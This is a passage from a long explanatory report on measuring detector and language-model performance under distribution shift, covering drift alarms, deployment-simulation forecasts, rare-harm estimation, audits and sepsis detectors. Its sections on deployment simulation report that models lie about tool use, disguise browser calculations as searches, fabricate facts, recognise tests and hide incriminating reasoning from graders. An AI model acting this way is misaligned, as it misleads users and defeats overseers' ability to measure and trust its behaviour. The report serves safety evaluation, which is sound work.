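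All these methods predict accuracy, which is a poor measure of a detector whose target is rare. If 0.5% of posts are hateful and recall falls from 80% to zero, accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. Hardly any of the reported prediction errors are that small, so a detector could stop catching hate speech altogether without a noticeable change in its predicted accuracy.

### What later tests found

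*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten such methods ranked models by their accuracy after a shift, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the method tends to rank worse models higher. The last column counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method.

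| Data | Shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Satellite images | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| Online comments | Demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 of 9 |
| Tumour images | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays | Hardest patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

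Most methods did well on artificial corruption, which earlier studies had tested most often, and badly on natural shifts. The comment data is the closest match to hate-speech detection. Thresholded confidence and agreement ranked models fairly well on it, but another method had a correlation of −0.85. A method that ranks models well may still give poor estimates. Garg and colleagues reported an average error of 7 points in a similar test on the same collection.

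Yu and colleagues attribute the methods' failures on hard subgroups to shortcuts. In one collection of portraits, for example, most blond people are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check this explanation, the researchers tested each category of another image collection separately, which gave them subgroups without a strong shortcut. Five of the methods worked about as well on these subgroups as on ordinary style changes.

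The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data may also be less common than the benchmarks suggest. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets that break the pattern. In the subsets they found, some containing more than half of the test items, models with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new data. For example, MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that were better overall but worse for patients with pleural conditions. A linear trend across the whole test set can therefore hide a group for which the detector that looks better overall is worse. Because the algorithm deliberately looks for such subsets, its results don't show how often live traffic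 would resemble one.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears because popular benchmarks lack shifts in which a shortcut becomes harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also make the relationship negative. Hate-speech data often have both shortcuts and noisy labels, so a developer shouldn't assume that the filter with the best historical score will work best in use.

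New methods can still work well in a narrow setting. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of one method's estimates of the error rate were off by less than 0.1. But 0.1 is ten percentage points, enough to confuse a detector that errs on 5% of items with one that errs on 15%.

### What a drift alarm detects

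A drift alarm has a more modest aim, which is to report that new data differ from old data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of a two-step design:

1. Compress each item into a few numbers, because statistical tests work badly on raw images or text.
2. Run a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

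The best way to compress an item was to use the existing classifier's probability for each class. The researchers compared the old and new distributions of each probability separately, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of comparisons. Across simulated shifts in two image collections, this method detected the shift in 47% of cases with 100 new items, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Large distortions were easy to detect, but when the researchers removed some or all of the images of one class, the method detected the change in only 40% of cases with 1,000 items. A small change in the frequency of a rare target would probably be even harder to detect.

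An alarm can go off even when the detector is no less accurate than before. In one test, the old data showed objects photographed from one side and the new data showed the same objects from the other. The alarm correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy had not suffered. The alarm also went off for the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

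As traffic grows, harmless changes become more likely to trigger alarms, because a large sample makes tiny differences statistically significant. On a platform with a million posts a day, a rise in the alert rate from 1.45% to 1.50% would be significant at the usual 5% level, even though the cause might only be posts about a football match. A daily test at that level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance how large a change is worth investigating.

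If a test finds no shift, that is only weak evidence that the detector still works. The test compares inputs, so it can't detect that a common word has become a slur if people use it as often as before. Testing the filter's scores instead of the posts can hide more changes. If the filter gives posts with a new slur the same low scores as ordinary posts, the test will find nothing. Testing scores detected most shifts in the experiments, but it can't detect some of the filter's most confident mistakes.

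Rabanser and colleagues' method for judging whether a shift is harmful requires labels. They trained a second classifier to tell old items from new ones, labelled the items it most confidently identified as new, and checked the original classifier's accuracy on those. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the items. The method is good for finding problems quickly, but the most unusual items are not a random sample, so measuring overall accuracy still requires a labelled audit of live data.

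## Can a language model's behaviour in use be predicted before release?

A misuse classifier has a single task, and its developer can list what it should flag. A language model writes many kinds of replies, so it can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Before release, the model's developer wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in use and how often.

The usual tests are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use because developers deliberately choose hard prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test rates with rates in ordinary use for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The model produced hateful content on 5.7% of the hard prompts and in 0.039% of replies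 in ordinary use, about 1/150 of the test rate. For sexual content, the rate in use was about 1/60 of the test rate. The hard prompts produced no extremist replies, but about five in 100,000 replies in use were extremist. Because the ratio varies so much between categories, no single conversion factor would turn these test rates into forecasts.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a spam filter can't do. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

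### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid both problems by replaying real conversations with the new model:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and write grading instructions for every kind worth tracking.
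5. Have another language model grade the replies. The share that it flags for each kind is the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecast and the grading instructions. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex, so its forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

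Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind. The researchers registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new forecast on 20 April. The main results come from the new forecast, which they registered after the release but one day before they first looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to predict is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, which gives 27 cases:

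| Cases | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Half of the hard prompts' misses in the first row are in extremism. No model failed on any of the hard extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change each time. The simulation was right all three times, but on little evidence, because its GPT-5.4 forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to only two or three flagged replies.

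A developer reading a forecast doesn't know which rates will change by 1.5 times, so the last row is a better guide to how far to trust a predicted direction, though the first row covers the changes that matter most. The simulation's one miss in that row was for GPT-5.2, when it predicted a fall in sexual content but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

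| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, would fall by 85%. Calculator hacking tripled instead, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

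The simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common kinds dominate that average. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind. Twenty kinds from one release are too few to settle which method is better.

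Two more favourable figures should also be compared with the assumption that rates will not change from the previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a median error of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Most of the correlation exists because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

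The paper attributes the weak overall result partly to the many rates that hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast beat the old rate in eight. But using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it was bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed.

The simulation had a smaller error than rates estimated from the hard prompts for six of nine kinds (p = 0.047). That figure includes corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat it as confirmatory. The forecast made before the release gave p = 0.13. The evidence so far that simulation beats hard prompts is moderate, and there is no good evidence that it beats the previous rate on average.

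The grader adds further uncertainty. Most of these rates are below 50 per 100,000, so a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 per 100,000 to each. The forecasts and the observed rates both rely on the same grader, so agreement between them shows that the simulation can predict how often the grader flags replies, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

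The search for unfamiliar misbehaviour has succeeded once. The researchers later ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. It should have found any with a prevalence above 0.003%, if it reliably detects anything that occurs ten times.

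### Old conversations and an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose the three rates for some misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies, are:

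- 12 in the forecast, from the old model's conversations
- 10 in the replay of the new model's conversations
- 40 in real use

The first two rates differ only in the conversations, which account for an error of a factor of 1.2. The last two come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the simulated environment accounts for an error of a factor of 4. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 3.3.

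In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. Differences in tools are another likely cause. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so a replay with a different browser set-up can easily get its rate wrong.

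This is encouraging for the method, since a developer can repair software but can't know in advance what users will ask. But the finding covers only four chat models from one family, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence that the method would hold up after a large change in what a model can do, which would probably change what people use it for.

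A developer can look for environment errors before release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and comparing the results with real use. The published rates suggest that this check would have revealed a problem with harassment, which occurred at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 in the simulation of GPT-5.2 and 56.0 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But this correction doesn't always help, and it would have made four of the nine disallowed-content forecasts worse.

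Using more recent conversations might reduce the other error. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions, so it is hard to say how much came from users.

### Whether the model recognises the test

OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It can also grow during training. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model.

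Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model read each conversation and the reasoning the model wrote before replying. For comparison, they used standard tests of capability, such as coding and mathematics problems, and of alignment, such as opportunities to cheat or deceive.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
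| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The judge recognised standard tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations look like ordinary use. The gap between the columns is weaker evidence of how often models act on their suspicions. Capability tests were almost always recognisable, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test during them. Nearly all of the 27% also comes from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. The comparison also excluded the hard prompts that were the alternative to the simulation. Those prompts come from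 real traffic, so they may be much less recognisable than the 99% figure suggests.

A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. This matters more for recent models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples in which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reasoned at length. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

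### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model works as an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. One task can involve hundreds of these actions, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that run, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

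To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed differences that another model would notice.

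A simulation can look realistic and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI checked the rates more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, and describes the results as just about within the error bars of the rates in real use. This tests the simulated tools, but not whether old tasks can predict how a new model will behave.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 include estimates of disallowed content from replayed traffic. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, as it did for many kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 study, some of the drop in flags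 could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but an outside auditor could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

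In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models and looked at the larger errors. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate a common problem from a very rare one, but are often too imprecise to show whether a new model is better than the last.

The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so there were few opportunities for such failures.

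Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to identify without knowing how sure the model was.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts, may drive both scores. GPT-5.4 might also judge other OpenAI models leniently. A second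 judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a failure, and it would take about 30 million to raise that chance to 95%. A service with a billion conversations a day would see about 100 failures in that time. OpenAI says its own experiments are limited to behaviour that occurs in at least one of every 200,000 messages.

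Researchers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how close each query came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that gets a safe answer in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. The highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

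The method estimates the elicitation probability of every test query, takes the ten highest, and fits a line to the scores −log(−log p), plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a high value is. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries. In simpler terms, write each probability as 10 to the power −k. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the highest value to expect among 100 queries is 0.01% (k = 4), and among 1,000 queries 0.1% (k = 3). The factor is 3/4, so the forecasts are:

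| Queries | k | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the example, an error of up to that size would give a range of 0.2% to 20% at 100,000 queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

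Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The largest deployment in the study was only 1,000 times the size of the test, and a language model wrote the queries for both. Jones and colleagues did not test any shift between the two sets. Real attackers change their requests when one fails, which could make the highest values grow faster than the line predicts.

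Estimating a small elicitation probability can take thousands of answers to the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled at random for each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

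With so many answers, rare grading errors could inflate these figures. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would get at least one flag. Olmo's figure was only 18%, so the grader's error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations so that it complies more often. They then correct for the change by importance weighting, as is done for covariate shift. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and the estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the harmful answers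 that the original would give.

An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to a similar one, because harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore also extrapolate from many requests to unseen ones. Like the line in Anthropic's study, this extrapolation works only if the unseen requests resemble those in the test. A new tool or product can prompt requests unlike any in the old conversations, and extrapolating from those conversations cannot show how the model will respond to the new requests.

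## What can only be learned from live use?

Tests on old data can't show how people respond to a detector's alerts, or how their responses change the data collected afterwards. An operator can find out by first running the detector on live data without acting on its alerts, then acting on them for part of the traffic and comparing outcomes there with the rest.

### Shadow deployment and staged release

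In shadow deployment, a hate-speech filter scores every new post, but moderators never see the scores. The platform learns how often the filter would raise an alert and, if reviewers label a sample, how often it would be right. Shadow deployment also reveals faults such as cut-off posts or missing data. The filter hasn't removed anything, so it can't have affected the labels.

Shadow deployment doesn't show how moderators will respond. They might read 100 flagged posts a day carefully but approve most of 10,000 out of habit.

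A staged release applies the filter to 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, then everyone, and stops if results cross preset limits. On a platform with a million posts a day, the 1% stage covers about 10,000. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms a day, so a doubling would be obvious immediately. A fall in recall would take longer to notice, because somebody has to find the hateful posts the filter missed. Problems that depend on volume, such as overloaded moderators, may appear only at the last stage.

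If the platform chooses the early users at random, the rest form a fair comparison group, and the release becomes a randomised trial. Randomising whole teams or hospitals is often better than randomising single items, because staff who see alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

### Estimating recall from a labelled audit

Suppose a filter processes 1,000,000 items and flags 10,000. Reviewers label a random sample of each group:

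| Group | Items | Labelled | Targets found | Estimated targets in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 6,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) | 1,980 |

The estimated recall is 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,980) = 75%.

This recall estimate depends heavily on the four missed targets. At 95% confidence, a count of four is compatible with an expected count of about 1.1 to 10.2 per 2,000 items. The filter may therefore have missed between 540 and 5,070 targets, which would put recall anywhere from 92% down to 54%. The uncertainty in precision, which is 60% plus or minus four points, changes recall by little more than one point.

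Extra labels should therefore go to unflagged items. If reviewers labelled 8,000 of them and found 16 targets, the range for recall would narrow to 65–84%. An operator who had promised at least 75% recall still couldn't tell whether the filter achieved it.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed targets are often concentrated just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by labelling a larger share of the items there. Suppose the 1,980 missed targets are distributed like this:

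| Score | Items | Missed targets | Labelled | Items each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 67 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 380 | 1,400 | 679 |

To keep the estimate unbiased, each target found in the upper band counts as 67 missed targets, and each one found in the lower band counts as 679. If the 2,000 labels were spread at random, the standard error of the estimated number of missed targets would be about 990. This design lowers it to about 600, and random sampling would need about 5,400 labels to match that.

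Both bands need labels, because if a filter gives posts with a new slur very low scores, all of those posts are in the lower band. Even 1,400 labels there are a weak check, since the band could still contain about 2,000 missed targets when none of the labelled posts is a target.

### How acting on alerts changes the labels

Suppose 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unless doctors treat them early. A detector flags 600 of them and 900 other patients, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 40%. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent sepsis in 200 of the 600. The hospital's records now show 800 cases, of which the detector flagged 400. Measured recall is 50% and measured precision is 27%, because the 200 successes count as false alarms. Retraining on these records would train the detector to classify such patients as not at risk.

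Alerts can also inflate a detector's measured performance. Many studies count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered certain tests and antibiotics. If alerts prompt such orders for 100 of the 900 other patients, and these patients also meet the remaining criteria, the records would show 100 more correct alerts. If the alerts prevented no cases, measured recall would then be 64% and precision 47%.

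Moderation has an easier solution, because removing a post doesn't change whether it was hateful. The platform can keep a copy and have reviewers label it without telling them what the filter decided. Labels become unreliable when they depend on something that removal affects. For example, removed posts collect few user reports, so they look harmless to a platform that relies on reports. A platform that treats removal as proof of hate will count every false alarm as a correct detection.

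When a model issues an alert about a patient, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Stanford MSE 125 therefore recommends a randomised holdout, in which some randomly chosen cases are handled without the model's predictions. The same chapter outlines performative prediction, a theory from 2020 about how the data distribution changes when people act on a model's predictions. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the most accurate one on the distribution that results from its own use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model can still be wrong. For example, police might follow a model's predictions and patrol one district more heavily, and the extra arrests there would appear to confirm the predictions even if crime were equally common elsewhere.

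### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-records software, released a sepsis detector in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays there from 2018 and 2019 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

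The detector raised an alert in 18% of those stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of all sepsis patients.

Part of the gap in AUC came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't very useful clinically.

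A later study of 77,000 patients examined the timing, using scores that the detector had already produced in routine care. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

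The researchers suspect that the detector was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered. This is a form of leakage, because the information arrives too late to be useful. Early prediction is also harder for any detector, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They chose a threshold for each system that gave a recall of 60%:

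| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Precision | Recall, counting excluded cases as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the detector gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

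The hospitals' thresholds differ so much that one couldn't safely use another's. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there.

The new version largely fixed the timing problem. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

The old version ran in the background without alerting staff, and its AUC was lower at every site, between 0.65 and 0.84. This comparison may favour the new version, because only its alerts could prompt the orders that define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy. They point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version. The steady rates are only moderately reassuring, because extra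 diagnoses and prevented cases could cancel out.

The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each hospital visit once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score during a stay separately, the AUC was lower, between 0.72 and 0.83. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before the onset of sepsis. Staff who were alerted to every score above the threshold would have to check 24 to 69 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within four hours.

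More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Do alerts improve care?

A detector with a poor AUC can still be useful if staff respond well to it. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of a sepsis alert with 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the alert system as Epic's. For half the patients, doctors saw a flag and a pharmacist received a notification, while the alert stayed hidden for the rest, according to Case Western Reserve University.

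The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Over the following four weeks, patients in the alert group had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. Deaths in hospital and length of stay did not differ significantly, according to Hospital Healthcare. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so a simpler detector with the same notification might have worked as well.

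Other trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one in a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of patients with alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the others. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes one trial that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect. It also describes an evaluation in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced a detector, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect once the researchers allowed for changes in a comparison group.

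Staged releases without randomisation can mislead in the same way. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) studied Korean hospitals that introduced a detector at different times. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died in hospital with the detector in use and 9.8% without it. But patients with alerts did not receive critical care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner. The detector may have helped in some other way, or care may have improved over the same period for unrelated reasons.

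Live use can also reveal practical problems that have little to do with accuracy. Google tested a detector of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in 11 Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues, 2020) reports that the detector rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no dark room for taking them. If a detector finds 90% of cases in the photographs it accepts and the disease is equally common in the rest, it finds only 71% of all cases by itself. The main difficulty in the clinics was getting usable photographs. In a later Thai study of more than 7,600 patients (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), the detector found 91% of sight-threatening cases with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

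The best evidence in favour of a medical detector comes from a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, the equivalent of missed targets in an audit, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

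The two percentages imply that most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and the other 26 appeared between screenings. A 12% reduction lowers that 26 to about 23. If the groups were of equal size, screening with AI must have found about 95 cancers to reach 80.5% of the total. So screening found about 21 more cancers, while only three fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have done harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish them.

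### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and systems for uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, but not ordinary content moderation. Three of its requirements concern distribution shift:

- **Data (Article 10):** Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or other setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.
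- **Accuracy (Articles 13 and 15):** A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions must state the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it.
- **Monitoring (Article 72):** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the first two. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. For these products, the European Commission can also limit some requirements where other laws give equal protection.

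Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

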